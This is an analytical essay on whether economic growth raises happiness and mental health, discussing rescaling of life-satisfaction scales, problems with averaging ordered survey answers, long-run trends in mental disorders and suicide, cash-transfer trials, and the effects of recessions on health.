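All tests of the Easterlin paradox treat a 7 in one decade as equal to a 7 in another. That may be a mistake, because GDP can grow twentyfold but nobody can give a happiness score above 10. The top of the Cantril ladder is "the best possible life for you", which Deaton described in 2008 as "a shifting standard that will move upwards with rising living standards". If a woman in 1960 and her granddaughter in 2010 both answer 7, the granddaughter may have a better life but be comparing it with a better ideal.

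### Adaptation and rescaling

Suppose a couple rate their lives at 7 out of 10 in a damp flat, and at 7 again five years after moving to a dry house. If the cause is adaptation, they have got used to the house and feel no better than they did in the flat. If it is rescaling, they are more satisfied than before but now expect more from a life before they rate it a 7. The move did them lasting good only in the second case.

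Survey records contain only the two 7s, which fit both accounts equally well. Either process can keep scores flat for decades, so researchers need information other than a longer series of scores to tell the two apart.

### Reconstructing satisfaction from memories

Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, used people's ratings of their own past. In their model, the score that people report depends on their satisfaction and on the position of the scale:

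reported score = (satisfaction − k) ÷ d

*k* is how far the bottom of the scale has moved up since the first survey, and *d* is the scale's length relative to its length in that survey, so *k* starts at 0 and *d* at 1. Researchers cannot work out satisfaction, *k* and *d* from one reported score. But some surveys also asked people which step of the ladder they had stood on five years earlier. People answer that question on today's scale, so researchers can compare the answer with the score people gave at the time.

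In an invented country, people rate their lives at 7 in 2000 and at 7 again in 2005. In 2005 they place their lives of five years earlier at 6.2. Suppose that faulty memory makes this answer 0.1 too low, so the corrected figure is 6.3. The same lives were then worth 7 on the old scale and 6.3 on the new one. This could happen in two ways:

- The whole scale moved up by 7 − 6.3 = 0.7 points. Satisfaction in 2005 is then 7 + 0.7 = 7.7 on the scale of 2000.
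- The bottom stayed where it was and the scale stretched upwards by a factor of 7 ÷ 6.3 = 1.11. Satisfaction in 2005 is then 7 × 1.11 = 7.8.

The two results are close after five years, but if people kept giving the same answers for 45 years, satisfaction would reach 13.3 with the shifting scale and 18.1 with the stretching one.

To estimate the memory error, Prati and Senik asked about 1,600 Americans to rate their lives in January 2024. Two weeks later, they asked the same people to rate their lives as they had been two weeks before. People's standards should hardly change in that time, so Prati and Senik attributed the difference to memory. On average, the remembered scores were 0.12 points lower than the original ones. They then assumed that the error is just as large over five years. As a check, they compared the incomes that 557 British people remembered with the incomes they had reported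 at the time. The average error was about the same after two years as after one.

### The American reconstruction, 1959 to 2008

For the United States, Prati and Senik combined Cantril's original survey of 1959 with 18 later Gallup surveys and grouped them into five-year periods.

| | 1959–63 | 1979–83 | 2004–08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported ladder score | 6.6 | 6.6 | 7.1 |
| Reconstructed, if the whole scale shifted | 6.6 | 9.6 | 12.7 |
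| Reconstructed, if the scale stretched | 6.6 | 10.8 | 17.2 |
| Real GDP per person | $18,600 | $29,900 | $50,800 |

The small rise in reported scores came mostly when Gallup switched from one survey series to another, and there is no clear trend within each series. By contrast, reconstructed satisfaction either nearly doubled or rose about 2.6-fold, while GDP per person rose 2.7-fold.

With a shifting scale, the reconstructed rise is just the sum of the improvements that people perceived. In the nine periods after the first, Americans rated their present lives about 0.8 points higher, on average, than their lives of five years before. Subtracting 0.12 for memory leaves 0.68, and

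9 × 0.68 ≈ 6.1 points

which takes the score from 6.6 to 12.7.

Neither version is believable if taken literally. In both, the average American life of 2004–08 lies well beyond the best life Americans of 1959 could imagine for themselves. In the version with a shifting scale, the worst possible life also rises to 5.6 on the 1959 scale, only one point below the average life of 1959–63. Prati and Senik acknowledge that happiness probably did not double. Because their method assumes people do not adapt, they treat the reconstruction as an upper limit and think true satisfaction lies between it and the reported scores.

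### The pandemic, Ukraine and parenthood

Prati and Senik also applied the method to events that seem not to show up in ordinary scores. Ukrainians placed themselves at 4.66 on the ladder in 2018 and at 4.67 in 2023, the second year of Russia's full-scale invasion. But in 2023 they rated their lives five years earlier at 6.56. The reconstructed score for 2023 is 2.7 if the scale shifted and 3.3 if it shrank. It is hard to believe that the war left Ukrainians as satisfied as before, so this is good evidence that scores can stay steady when satisfaction changes a lot. It also shows that people do not always remember the past as worse.

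The results for the pandemic are less convincing. Germans reported slightly higher life satisfaction in 2020 (7.69) than in 2019 (7.61), but in 2022 they remembered 2020 as much worse than 2019 (6.58 against 7.17). The German reconstruction consists of these memories plus the 0.12 correction, so it shows that people later thought of 2020 as a bad year, which may differ from how they felt at the time. In France, reconstructed satisfaction fell by about 0.1 points in 2020, and the memory correction accounts for the entire fall. French respondents that year gave the present and the year before the same average score. This was still unusual, because in the previous three years they had rated the present 0.1 to 0.2 points higher.

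Parents often report lower satisfaction after having a child, which has long puzzled researchers. In German data from the 1980s, reported satisfaction fell by 0.15 points in the year of a birth. Reconstructed satisfaction rose by 0.20 points if the scale is assumed to stretch, and by a statistically insignificant 0.05 if it is assumed to shift. Prati and Senik suggest that children make people happier but also raise their idea of the best possible life. New parents may instead come to think less of their lives before the child. If the memory error is larger than 0.12, the positive effect weakens and may become negative.

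Prati and Senik found that events such as marriage or a new job explained 1.5% to 2.2% of the yearly changes in reconstructed satisfaction in Germany, compared with 1.1% for reported satisfaction. In a British panel of 990 people, the figures were 10% to 11% and 2.8%, respectively. This better fit is weak evidence for rescaling. With a shifting scale, the yearly change in reconstructed satisfaction is the difference between two answers in the same interview, so differences in mood between interviews affect it less. People who have just found a job may also remember the previous year as worse than it felt.

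### Whether people remember their past correctly

The American result depends almost entirely on the size of the memory error. If people remembered their satisfaction five years earlier as 0.8 points lower than it was, rather than 0.12, the rise found after allowing for a shifting scale would disappear. Prati and Senik still found an increase when they assumed errors of up to 0.6 points, but at 0.6 the increase was about 1.8 points instead of 6.1.

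In 2001 Easterlin gave a reason to expect a large error. He thought people looking back recall what they had, not how they felt, and judge it by their present standards. A man who was content with an old car may now remember those years as a hardship. The two-week test cannot detect this error, because people's circumstances and standards hardly change in two weeks. The income test cannot detect it either, because people do not need a standard to report a sum in pounds.

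In *Feeling Good or Feeling Better?*, Prati and Senik (2020) used about 112,000 British interviews in which people rated their lives from 1 to 7 and said whether they were more or less satisfied than a year earlier. About 17% reported an improvement, and about 8% a decline, that did not appear in their scores. Prati and Senik treated these differences as errors of memory.

Whether people reported more or less improvement than their scores showed depended on how happy they were. Prati and Senik estimated that a typical employed, married woman whose score had stayed at 6 had a 34% chance of saying she was more satisfied than a year before and a 5% chance of saying she was less satisfied. If her score had stayed at 3, she had a 4% chance of saying she was more satisfied and a 34% chance of saying she was less satisfied.

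If everyone had started rating their lives more strictly, people whose rating stayed at 3 should also have felt that their lives had improved. It seems more likely that people's present satisfaction influenced their memories. A scale that widened at both ends could produce the same pattern, because a 6 would then stand for more satisfaction than before and a 3 for less. But neither version of the 2026 reconstruction allows for such widening.

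The 2020 study also included evidence that scales are stable. About 11,000 Germans chose one of nine drawings to describe how their satisfaction had changed over ten years. For each drawing, the average yearly scores of the people who chose it had roughly followed its shape. Both papers use data from the same French survey, the 2020 study as evidence that people understate their past happiness and the 2026 paper as evidence of rescaling.

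Some direct evidence also supports rescaling. In the 2024 American survey, 42% of people said their idea of the best possible life had risen over five years, 38% said it had not changed and 20% said it had fallen. However, the question included the example of an ideal income rising from $200,000 to $250,000, so some people may have been thinking of inflation.

O'Connor replied to the 2026 paper that changes in happiness can last, since most countries with long data series show an upward trend. He did not discuss memory. The upward trends are good evidence against the view that rising standards must keep scores flat, but scores can rise and still understate an improvement.

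O'Connor also argued that Easterlin always used "happiness" to mean how people judge their lives by their own changing standards. On this definition, people whose standards have become stricter are no happier than they report in surveys. The disagreement is partly about what the word means. But whether the couple in the dry house feel better than they did in the damp flat is a question of fact, even if nobody has found a reliable way to answer it.

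### Whether researchers can average ordered answers

Average happiness scores would be hard to interpret even if nobody's standards changed. Answers such as "very happy" and "pretty happy" have an order, but nobody knows how far apart they are. Suppose that in one year 15% of people are not too happy, 50% are pretty happy and 35% are very happy, and that 30 years later the shares are 10%, 60% and 30%. Whether the average rose or fell depends on how many points each answer gets.

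| Points for not too, pretty and very happy | Average, year 0 | Average, year 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0, 2, 3 | 2.05 | 2.10 |
| 0, 1, 3 | 1.55 | 1.50 |

*The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) argues that this problem affects almost all happiness research. Without further assumptions, researchers can say that one group is happier on average than another only if nobody in the happier group gives the lowest answer and nobody in the other group gives the highest. Real surveys almost never meet this condition. Researchers often assume instead that happiness follows a bell curve. But unless the two groups have exactly the same spread of happiness, some other curve that fits the answers equally well will reverse the ranking.

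In their empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) tested how the assumed distribution of happiness affects the American trend from 1973 to 2006. When they assumed a bell curve, they found, like earlier studies, that average happiness fell slightly and its spread narrowed. They then assumed a long tail of misery, which gives more weight to changes among the unhappiest people. With a moderately long tail, the link between happiness and GDP became positive, but it was statistically significant at the usual 5% level only when they assumed that happiness was slightly more lopsided than American incomes are. Average happiness could therefore have risen despite the flat survey trend, but only if relief from misery counts for far more than gains among the happiest.

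Bond and Lang also tested whether people in 14 European countries used a four-answer satisfaction scale the same way every year from the 1980s to 2002. They found that people did not, assuming that satisfaction follows a bell curve or a skewed version of one. This supports the idea that people's use of scales changes, but it does not show that they became stricter.

The main reply is that Bond and Lang's reversals are possible in theory but often require people to use the scale in odd ways. *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research?* (Kaiser and Vendrik, 2021) presents evidence that people treat the steps of a scale as roughly equal. In German data, Kaiser and Vendrik found that reversals of the effects of many demographic variables were either impossible or implausible.

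Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tested how much published research depends on assuming that survey answers are evenly spaced. In their experiments, most people treated the steps between answers as equal or nearly equal. Kaiser and Lepinteur then recalculated 28,000 estimates from 73 economics papers on well-being. They could reverse the sign of about 60% of the estimates if they allowed any spacing, and about 25% if they allowed only spacings that their experiments made plausible. Precise estimates usually kept their sign, but barely significant ones often did not. A trend close to zero, like the American one, is therefore probably easy to reverse.

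Kaiser and Lepinteur mention two ways to reduce the problem. Researchers can compare the happiness of the middle person in each group, because that comparison does not depend on how the answers are spaced. They can also measure how quickly people respond. People tend to hesitate when torn between two answers, so response times help show where they stand within a category.

None of this rules out rescaling. The steps on the scale could be equal within each year, but each step could stand for more satisfaction in 2010 than in 1960.

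### What a flat series can establish

If people treat the steps on the answer scale as roughly equal, a flat series shows that they have not become more satisfied by the standards of their own time, but they may still feel better than their grandparents did.

Even slight rescaling could hide the effect of growth. American GDP per person rose 2.7-fold over the period that Prati and Senik studied. At the slope of 0.4 that Oparina and colleagues found between individuals, this should have added

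0.4 × ln(2.7) ≈ 0.4 points

A shift of 0.4 points over half a century in how people use the satisfaction scale would hide the whole gain. That is only 7% of the shift Prati and Senik estimated, so even if most of their correction is memory error, surveys might still miss what growth did for satisfaction.

Comparisons between countries are less vulnerable to rescaling. If standards rose equally everywhere, every country's happiness trend would be too low by the same amount, and the differences between fast-growing and slow-growing countries would remain. Rescaling can explain the weak link between growth and happiness only if standards rose faster where output did. That is plausible, since people probably base their idea of the best possible life on what they see around them. But nobody has tested it over several decades, because Prati and Senik's long series covers only the United States.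 Gallup dropped the question about the past from its World Poll in 2009 and brought it back in 2023, so researchers may eventually be able to test it across countries.

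## Since the 1950s: Whether mental illness increased as economies grew

Counts of mental disorders can partly check the results of happiness surveys, because a diagnosis depends on particular symptoms rather than on how close someone feels to the best possible life. But few researchers have counted disorders the same way for long enough to compare the trend with economic growth.

### Surveys that repeated the same method

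The longest series comes from the Stirling County Study in Atlantic Canada. Murphy, Laird and colleagues (2000) report in *Incidence of depression in the Stirling County Study* that the prevalence of current depression was stable across random samples of adults from 1952, 1970 and 1992. The samples had about 1,000, 1,200 and 1,400 people, and *Lifetime experience of multiple common mental disorders and 19-year mortality* reports participation above 79% in each.

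Murphy and colleagues found that 5% of adults in one Canadian county were depressed in both 1952 and 1970. The original method gave a lower figure for 1992 because the everyday words for low mood had changed, but a revised method gave 5% in both 1970 and 1992. Canadian output per person more than doubled between 1952 and 1992. Samples of this size would have revealed a doubling of depression, but they could easily have missed a rise from 5% to 6.5%, and one county may not represent the country.

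Two national surveys in the United States also showed no change, over a shorter period. Interviewers visited 5,388 people aged 18 to 54 in 1990–92 and 4,319 in 2001–03, and asked about symptoms of anxiety, mood and substance use disorders. The share with a disorder in the past year was 29.4% in the first survey and 30.5% in the second, a difference well within sampling error. The diagnostic manual had changed in between, so the comparison depends partly on an estimate of who would have met the newer criteria in 1990–92, based on symptoms covered in both surveys.

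Between the two surveys, the share of all respondents who had received treatment for emotional problems in the past year rose from 12.2% to 20.1%. About half of the people treated had none of the disorders in the survey. Judged by treatment alone, mental illness would have appeared to increase by almost two thirds. The second survey coincided with a recession and the attacks of 11 September 2001, so wider treatment may have prevented an increase in mental illness. The researchers thought it more likely that treatment had done little to reduce prevalence, because much of it was brief or of poor quality.

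### Why some studies found a large increase

Earlier American surveys had suggested that depression was becoming much more common. *Anxiety and depression*, by Murphy, Horton and colleagues, traces this view to a large survey programme that asked people about their whole lives. In that programme, people born after the Second World War reported more depression, and at younger ages, than people born earlier.

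Forgetting can produce this pattern. Suppose that in every generation, 10% of people have an episode of depression before the age of 25. In a survey, 9% of 25-year-olds report one, but only 4% of 65-year-olds do, because more of them have forgotten the episode or now think of it as an ordinary bad time. Depression among the young then seems to have more than doubled in 40 years, although the rate has not changed. Costello and colleagues (2006) pooled 26 samples of children and adolescents who had described their symptoms at the time, and found no increase in depression from one generation to the next.

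In *Birth cohort increases in psychopathology among young Americans, 1938-2007* (2010), Twenge, Gentile and colleagues did find an increase without relying on people's memories. They collected average scores on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long psychological questionnaire, for 63,706 college students between 1938 and 2007 and 13,870 high school students between 1951 and 2002. Recent students scored about one standard deviation higher on the clinical scales, and five times as many exceeded the usual cutoffs. The largest rise was in hypomania, which involves overactivity and unrealistic optimism. According to SDSU's *High-strung and Stressed Students More Common* (2010), 5% of college students exceeded the hypomania cutoff in 1938 and 40% in 2007.

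The fivefold increase comes partly from using a cutoff. If scores follow a bell curve and 5% of people exceed the cutoff, raising everyone's score by one standard deviation puts 26% above it. A shift of one standard deviation is still large, but it does not mean that five times as many students were ill. College students were also a small minority of young people in 1938 and a much broader group by 2007. This difference in who attended college cannot explain the whole increase, because scores rose among high school students too.

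Twenge and colleagues thought the results best fitted a cultural shift towards materialism and status and away from community and meaning. If growth encouraged that shift, it could have harmed mental health even as it raised incomes. But many things rose or fell steadily between 1938 and 2007, so a match between two long trends is weak evidence that one caused the other.

The student questionnaires and the population surveys may both be right, since they measured different things in different groups. Opposite trends among the young and the old can also cancel out. In Stirling County, depression became more common among younger women between 1970 and 1992 while the overall rate stayed the same. *The tide has turned* compared two groups of adults in early old age, each followed for about ten years. Depression developed in 15.4% of the group followed from 1992 and 13.1% of the group followed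 from 2002. After adjustment for age and sex, the risk was 29% lower in the later group.

### The near doubling of cases since 1990

The largest set of estimates comes from the Global Burden of Disease study. In May 2026, Santomauro, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders, 1990–2023*, estimated that 1.17 billion people had a mental disorder in 2023, up from 599 million in 1990. This is an increase of 95.5%, but most of it reflects a larger world population, which grew by about 52%. Age-standardised prevalence rose by 24.2%, from 11.4% to 14.2%, with a margin of error from 11% to 41%. The remainder is due to the changing age mix:

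1.52 (population) × 1.04 (age mix) × 1.24 (prevalence at a given age) ≈ 1.96

On a logarithmic scale, population growth accounts for about three fifths of the increase, higher prevalence for a third and changes in the age mix for the rest.

Almost all of the rise in age-standardised prevalence came from anxiety and major depression. Schizophrenia rose by only 1.4%, and bipolar disorder hardly changed. These are the estimates for anxiety and major depression, in cases per 100,000 people.

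| | 1990 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 1,993 | 2,261 | 2,816 |
| Anxiety disorders | 3,469 | 3,891 | 5,722 |

More than three quarters of the combined increase came in the four years after 2019, which included a pandemic and a deep recession. In the previous 29 years, depression rose by 13% and anxiety by 12%, while world output per person grew by more than half.

### How much rests on the model

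The data are also weakest for the jump after 2019. Most of the surveys date from 1980 to 2019, and researchers carried out few diagnostic surveys during or after the pandemic. Santomauro and colleagues therefore estimated recent rates of depression and anxiety partly from each country's COVID-19 death rate. For anxiety, they also used the share of people who reported worry in the Gallup World Poll.

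The study had no data for 75 of its 204 countries and territories, most of them poor or middle-income. For these places, the model relies on data from the wider region and on predictors such as deaths in war. *Over Three Decades of Mental Health in Sub‐Saharan Africa* reports that anxiety disorders in the region rose by 91% between 1990 and 2023, from 3.4% to 6.4% of people. But the recent surveys that showed rising anxiety and depression came mostly from rich countries. Santomauro and colleagues themselves advise caution in applying the trends to all ages and countries.

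Estimates for the same years have also changed from one round of the study to the next. *Global, regional, and national burden of 12 mental disorders in 204 countries* (2022), from an earlier round, found that the age-standardised burden of mental disorders, which weights each case by its severity, fell by 1% between 1990 and 2019. In a later round, as reported in *Global Burden and Inequalities in Mental Disorders Across Countries and Territories*, anxiety had risen 18% by 2021. In the 2026 paper, it had already risen 36% by 2020.

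New data explain some of these differences, but the method also changed. For the 2026 paper, Santomauro and colleagues added 12 corrections for differences between surveys and used a new model for depression, anxiety and autism. The old model, which they kept for most other disorders, was worse at picking up trends where data were scarce. This weakness could have hidden a real increase in earlier rounds, and it may be one reason schizophrenia and bipolar disorder look so stable.

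The OECD's *Trends and patterns in mental ill health*, also from 2026, puts the prevalence of mental disorders in the European Union at 17.0% in 1990 and 20.6% in 2023. The OECD took these figures from the same model as the global estimates, so they are not independent confirmation. They are higher than the global estimates partly because they include alcohol and drug disorders and count people with two disorders twice. Anxiety rose from 4.8% to 8.0% and major depression from 2.2% to 3.1%, and again most of the increase came after 2019. The OECD also cites evidence that mental health in Europe may have mostly returned to its pre-pandemic level, whereas in the model anxiety was highest in 2023.

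### Young people since about 2010

The evidence that mental health has declined is strongest for young people. Adults used to be most distressed in middle age, but the economists David Blanchflower, Alex Bryson and Xiaowei Xu showed in 2025 that this pattern had disappeared. Their main American data come from a large health survey that asks people on how many of the past 30 days their mental health was not good. They counted those who answered "30" as being in despair. Despair rose much more among young adults, especially young women, than among older adults, and it now declines with age.

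Blanchflower and his colleagues found a similar age pattern in Britain and in online surveys from 44 countries. The online surveys are weaker evidence because people choose to take part, and those with internet access in poor countries are not typical of their generation. The surveys also began too recently to show when the change happened. The World Happiness Report found that young people's ratings of their lives fell in North America but rose in central and eastern Europe, so the decline does not appear in every region or on every measure.

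GDP alone does not explain the timing of the decline. Young Americans' mental health continued to worsen through the 2010s, when output grew and unemployment fell. Growth had slowed since the financial crisis, but older Americans lived through the same slowdown without a comparable decline. Something inside or outside the economy must have affected the young differently.

The modelled estimates don't show a clear link with national wealth either. *The economic case for increased investment in the treatment of adolescents* reports that mental disorders among people aged 10 to 19 have increased since 1990 by 36% in highly developed countries, 26% in moderately developed countries and 40% in the least developed.

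Social media is the most popular explanation, because smartphones spread at about the right time and young people use them most. The OECD cites a meta-analysis of 143 studies, covering more than a million adolescents, that found a small link between social media use and anxiety or depression. But the link may exist because unhappy teenagers spend more time online, and some studies that followed the same adolescents over time found no link. Social media could also do harm indirectly, for example by reducing sleep.

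Other researchers blame insecure jobs, expensive housing or fear of climate change. In an international survey of more than 10,000 young people, 84% were at least moderately worried about the climate. Such worry is not a disorder, and a single survey cannot show whether it has made disorders more common. Bullying and sexual violence raise the risk of mental disorders, but Santomauro and colleagues found that exposure to them had stayed about the same since 1990, so they are unlikely to explain an increase.

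Young people may also have become more willing to describe their feelings as a mental health problem. Some of the clinicians and officials the OECD interviewed feared that social media encourages teenagers to diagnose themselves and treat normal emotions as illness. This could raise reported distress without changing how teenagers feel, but it could also make some of them feel worse.

### Falling suicide rates

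Suicide rates do not depend on what people are willing to tell an interviewer. According to the World Health Organization, the age-standardised suicide rate fell by 36% worldwide between 2000 and 2019. It fell in every region except the Americas, where it rose by 17%. The Global Burden of Disease study counts suicides as injuries, so its estimates of mental disorders do not reflect this decline.

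A falling suicide rate does not show that fewer people are depressed, because suicide also depends on access to lethal means. In England and Wales, suicides fell by about a third between the early 1960s and the mid-1970s, as the gas industry replaced poisonous coal gas with natural gas. Nobody has found a similar fall in depression in those years. Doctors and coroners also differ in how readily they record a death as suicide.

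Suicide rates have no consistent relationship with economic growth. China's rate fell steeply during its rapid growth after 1990, but South Korea's more than doubled between the mid-1990s and 2011 while its economy also grew fast.

According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 24 rose by 62% between 2007 and 2021. Greater openness about feelings cannot explain that rise, so the decline in young people's mental health seems to be partly real. But most of those who died were male, whereas reported distress rose more among girls and young women, so the two trends may have partly different causes.

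### How reporting, diagnosis and treatment affect each measure

This table shows how greater openness about mental illness, readier diagnosis and wider treatment would each affect the main measures if people's underlying mental health stayed the same, apart from any improvement from treatment.

| Measure | People become more open | Doctors diagnose more readily | More people get treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
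| Symptom questionnaires | Rises | Little direct effect | Falls if treatment works |
| Diagnostic interviews | Rises | Changes only if the criteria change | Falls if treatment works |
| Having ever had a diagnosis | Rises | Rises | Rises, because more people see a doctor |
| Treatment records | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Suicide deaths | Little direct effect | Little direct effect | Falls if treatment works |

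Measures that rely on a past diagnosis are the most likely to rise without any change in illness because, like treatment records, they partly reflect access to care. *National, State-Level, and County-Level Prevalence Estimates of Adults Aged ≥18 Years*, for example, is based on whether Americans said a health professional had ever told them they had a depressive disorder. In 2020 the estimated share who answered yes ranged from 10.7% in a county in Alaska to 31.9% in a county in West Virginia.

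Some researchers whom the OECD cites think changes of this kind explain the whole increase in Europe. They believe mental health has stayed about the same, while better knowledge and less stigma have revealed more mild and moderate cases. This explanation would fit the stable results from repeated interviews before 2003, but it fits the rise in youth suicide in the United States less well.

### Whether richer countries have more depression

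Some critics of growth claim that depression is a disease of rich countries. The Global Burden of Disease study groups countries by a development index that combines income per person, schooling and birth rates. Santomauro and colleagues report the years of healthy life lost to all mental disorders per 100,000 people in each group, adjusted for differences in age structure.

| Level of development | 1990 | 2023 | Change |
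|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,710 | 2,184 | +28% |
| High-middle | 1,551 | 2,029 | +31% |
| Middle | 1,439 | 1,853 | +29% |
| Low-middle | 1,542 | 2,064 | +34% |
| Low | 1,592 | 2,142 | +35% |

The burden is highest in the most developed countries, almost as high in the least developed, and lowest in the middle. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty, since the estimate for the most developed group could be from about 1,600 to 2,900. The burden grew at a similar pace in all five groups, although their economies grew at different rates. This is evidence against a link with growth, but it is weak because the way the model fills gaps in the data may make trends look alike. However, the model does not use national income to predict depression or anxiety, so it does not directly build in a link between them and GDP.

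The results of direct comparisons between surveys depend on the question. Bijl, de Graaf and Hiripi (2003) compared surveys from five countries and found that 17.0% of people in Chile, the poorest of the five, had had a mental or substance use disorder in the past year, compared with 29.1% in the United States. To make such comparisons more reliable, the World Health Organization organised surveys with a common interview. *Prevalence, severity, and unmet need for treatment of mental disorders* describes the first of them, which covered 60,463 adults in 14 countries, six of them less developed.

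Bromet and colleagues (2011) later used 18 countries from the same programme to study depression. In rich countries, 14.6% of people reported an episode at some point in their lives, compared with 11.1% in poorer ones. But 5.5% of people in rich countries and 5.9% in poorer ones reported an episode in the past year. Rich countries therefore had more depression only in the lifetime figures, which are more likely to be distorted by forgetting. People in rich countries may also be more likely to recognise and remember an episode as depression.

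Comparisons are even less reliable when studies use different methods. Lim, Tam and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of Depression in the Community from 30 Countries*, pooled 90 studies of more than 1.1 million adults. On average, 12.9% of people were depressed at the time of the study, 7.2% had been depressed in the past year and 10.8% at some point in their lives. In a single population, the first figure could not be the highest, because everyone who is depressed now also counts as having been depressed at some point in their life. The averages come from different studies in different places, and studies using questionnaires found more depression than those using interviews.

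Diagnostic criteria may also fit some cultures better than others, and people may hide symptoms where mental illness is considered shameful. Santomauro and colleagues estimate that the burden of mental disorders is 2.7 times as high in the Netherlands as in Viet Nam. The Netherlands is also one of seven countries where more than 30% of people with major depression receive at least minimally adequate treatment. In 90 countries, fewer than 5% do. If treatment greatly reduced prevalence, the Netherlands should have a relatively low rate. Either treatment has little effect on the total, or other factors, such as greater openness about symptoms, raise the Dutch figure.

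Rich countries also differ widely from one another. In the same estimates, the burden is 3,138 in Australia and New Zealand but 2,050 in the rich countries of Asia and the Pacific, such as Japan and South Korea. Sub-Saharan Africa's burden, at 2,219, is higher than that of these rich Asian and Pacific countries. National income is therefore a poor guide to how common mental disorders are, at least as researchers can currently measure them.

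## How growth, recession and poverty affect mental health

Within a country, poor people are more likely than rich people to have a mental disorder. *Poverty, Depression, and Anxiety* (Ridley, Rao and colleagues, 2020) reports that people with the lowest incomes in a community have depression, anxiety and other common disorders 1.5 to 3 times as often as those with the highest. In an Indian survey from 2015–16, 3.4% of the poorest fifth had recently been depressed, compared with 1.9% of the richest fifth.

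### Whether poverty causes illness or illness causes poverty

To find out whether income affects mental health or mental health affects income, researchers look for events that change people's incomes for reasons unrelated to their health. When a factory closes, for example, everyone there loses their job, healthy or not. After closures in Austria, men spent more on antidepressants and on hospital treatment for mental health problems. In rural Indonesia, depression and suicide became more common where rainfall damaged harvests than where it improved them.

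Mental illness also makes people poorer. In a trial in Goa, India, with 495 depressed adults, counsellors without specialist training gave some of them a short course of therapy. Three months later, 64% of the treated patients had recovered, compared with 39% of the others, and the treated patients could work 2.3 more days a month than the others. After a year they were still less depressed, but the difference in working days was no longer statistically significant. Ridley and colleagues also cite a pooled analysis of 36 trials in developing countries, in which people worked more after treatment for mental illness.

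### Randomised cash transfers

The best evidence that poverty harms mental health comes from trials that give money to poor people or villages chosen at random. *Do cash transfers alleviate common mental disorders in low- and middle-income countries?* (Wollburg, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) pooled 11 trials that measured depression and anxiety during the payments or soon afterwards. Recipients' scores were 0.10 standard deviations better than those of similar people who received nothing.

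An improvement of that size would move someone in the middle of the ranking past about 4 people in every 100. Orkin and Ridley, in *Psychology and Cash Transfers*, estimate that the payments reduce the number of people with scores that suggest depression by 3 to 5 in every 100. For example, if 40 out of 100 poor people had such scores, the payments would reduce that to about 36. Losing a job harms mental health considerably more than a typical payment improves it.

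The mental health benefit of cash transfers fades over time. In five trials that measured it two to nine years after the payments ended, the improvement was 0.05 standard deviations and may have been zero. McGuire and Kaiser, in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Cash Transfers*, pooled 45 studies, not all randomised, and found an improvement of 0.07 in mental health after two years on average. Orkin and Ridley cite an estimate from this research that the effect of a typical payment would take about ten years to disappear. Few studies last longer than five years, so this estimate is partly extrapolation.

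The true effect may also be smaller. Wollburg and colleagues calculated that if favourable results were 40% more likely to be published than others, the immediate improvement would be only about 0.04.

These results might seem to imply that growth should steadily reduce mental illness, but the fading could explain why it doesn't. According to Orkin and Ridley, doubling a household's income through cash transfers improves mental health and well-being by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first year, and the gain shrinks by about 0.02 each year. Growth of 2% a year is about one thirty-fifth of a doubling, so it would add about 0.006 a year. If each year's gain faded over ten years, the total would level off at

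0.006 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.8 + … + 0.1) ≈ 0.03

standard deviations, too little for most surveys to detect. The calculation may be too pessimistic, because recipients eventually spend a grant, whereas growth keeps incomes higher.

Another possible explanation, from Ridley and colleagues, is that mental health depends more on relative than on absolute poverty. The trials cannot easily separate the two, because recipients become less poor both in absolute terms and relative to their neighbours.

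People also get more than money from a job. Among refugees in Bangladesh who had little chance to work, a paid job improved mental health four times as much as the same money without work. This fits Keynes's view that people need some work to be contented, although these refugees are an extreme case.

### How deaths can fall in a recession while distress rises

Recessions make people less satisfied with their lives, but fewer people may die during them. *Are Recessions Good for Your Health?* (Ruhm, 2000) found that when unemployment rose by one percentage point in the United States between 1972 and 1991, total deaths fell by 0.5% and road deaths by 3%, but suicides rose by 1.3%.

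Suicides are too rare to affect total deaths much. In a population of one million with 9,000 deaths a year, 120 of them suicides, these percentages mean about 45 fewer deaths overall, even with one or two more suicides. Ruhm thought people looked after themselves better in a slump by smoking less, exercising more and eating better.

In *Recessions, Healthy No More?*, Ruhm (2013) found that by 2009 total deaths in the United States no longer had any clear link with unemployment. Deaths from accidental poisoning, which include drug overdoses, had begun to rise in downturns. Ruhm's explanation was that people whose mental health got worse were increasingly taking drugs that could cause a fatal overdose.

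*Lives versus Livelihoods* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues, 2025) reached a different result for the recession of 2007 to 2009. The researchers compared places where unemployment rose a lot with places where it rose less, and followed them until 2016. Each extra percentage point of unemployment lowered the death rate by 0.5%. Nationally, unemployment rose by 4.6 points, which implies about 2.3% fewer deaths a year. People aged 65 and over, few of whom had jobs, accounted for about three quarters of the avoided deaths. The researchers found little sign that healthier habits were the reason. Cleaner air, as factories and traffic slowed down, could explain between a fifth and all of the fall.

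They also found that suicides fell in the places where unemployment rose most, which contradicts Ruhm's earlier result. But their method cannot detect changes that affect the whole country, such as a general rise in distress, and the national suicide rate rose during those years. So that recession's effect on suicide is unclear.

The evidence that recessions increase distress is more consistent but not very rigorous. *The impact of the great economic crisis on mental health care* cites reviews that link recessions to worse mental health and more psychiatric admissions, but many of the underlying studies could not show that recessions were the cause. The Austrian factory closures provide better evidence that losing a job does harm.

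Both findings can be true because recessions affect people differently. Halliday (2013) followed individual Americans and found that a one-percentage-point rise in the unemployment rate raised working-age men's risk of dying within a year by 6%, with little or no effect on women or the elderly. A recession may cause some deaths among these men while cleaner air helps a larger number of old people live longer.

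Ruhm's 2000 study found some evidence that the harm a boom does to health shrinks or disappears if the growth lasts, so the effects of temporary booms don't imply that long-run growth is bad for health.

### Deaths of despair in the United States

The economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton coined the term "deaths of despair" for deaths from suicide, drug overdoses and alcoholic liver disease. In the United States, these deaths rose from about 65,000 in 1995 to about 158,000 in 2018. Over the same period, the population grew by less than a quarter and real GDP per person grew by more than 40%. The increase in deaths was concentrated among people without a four-year university degree.

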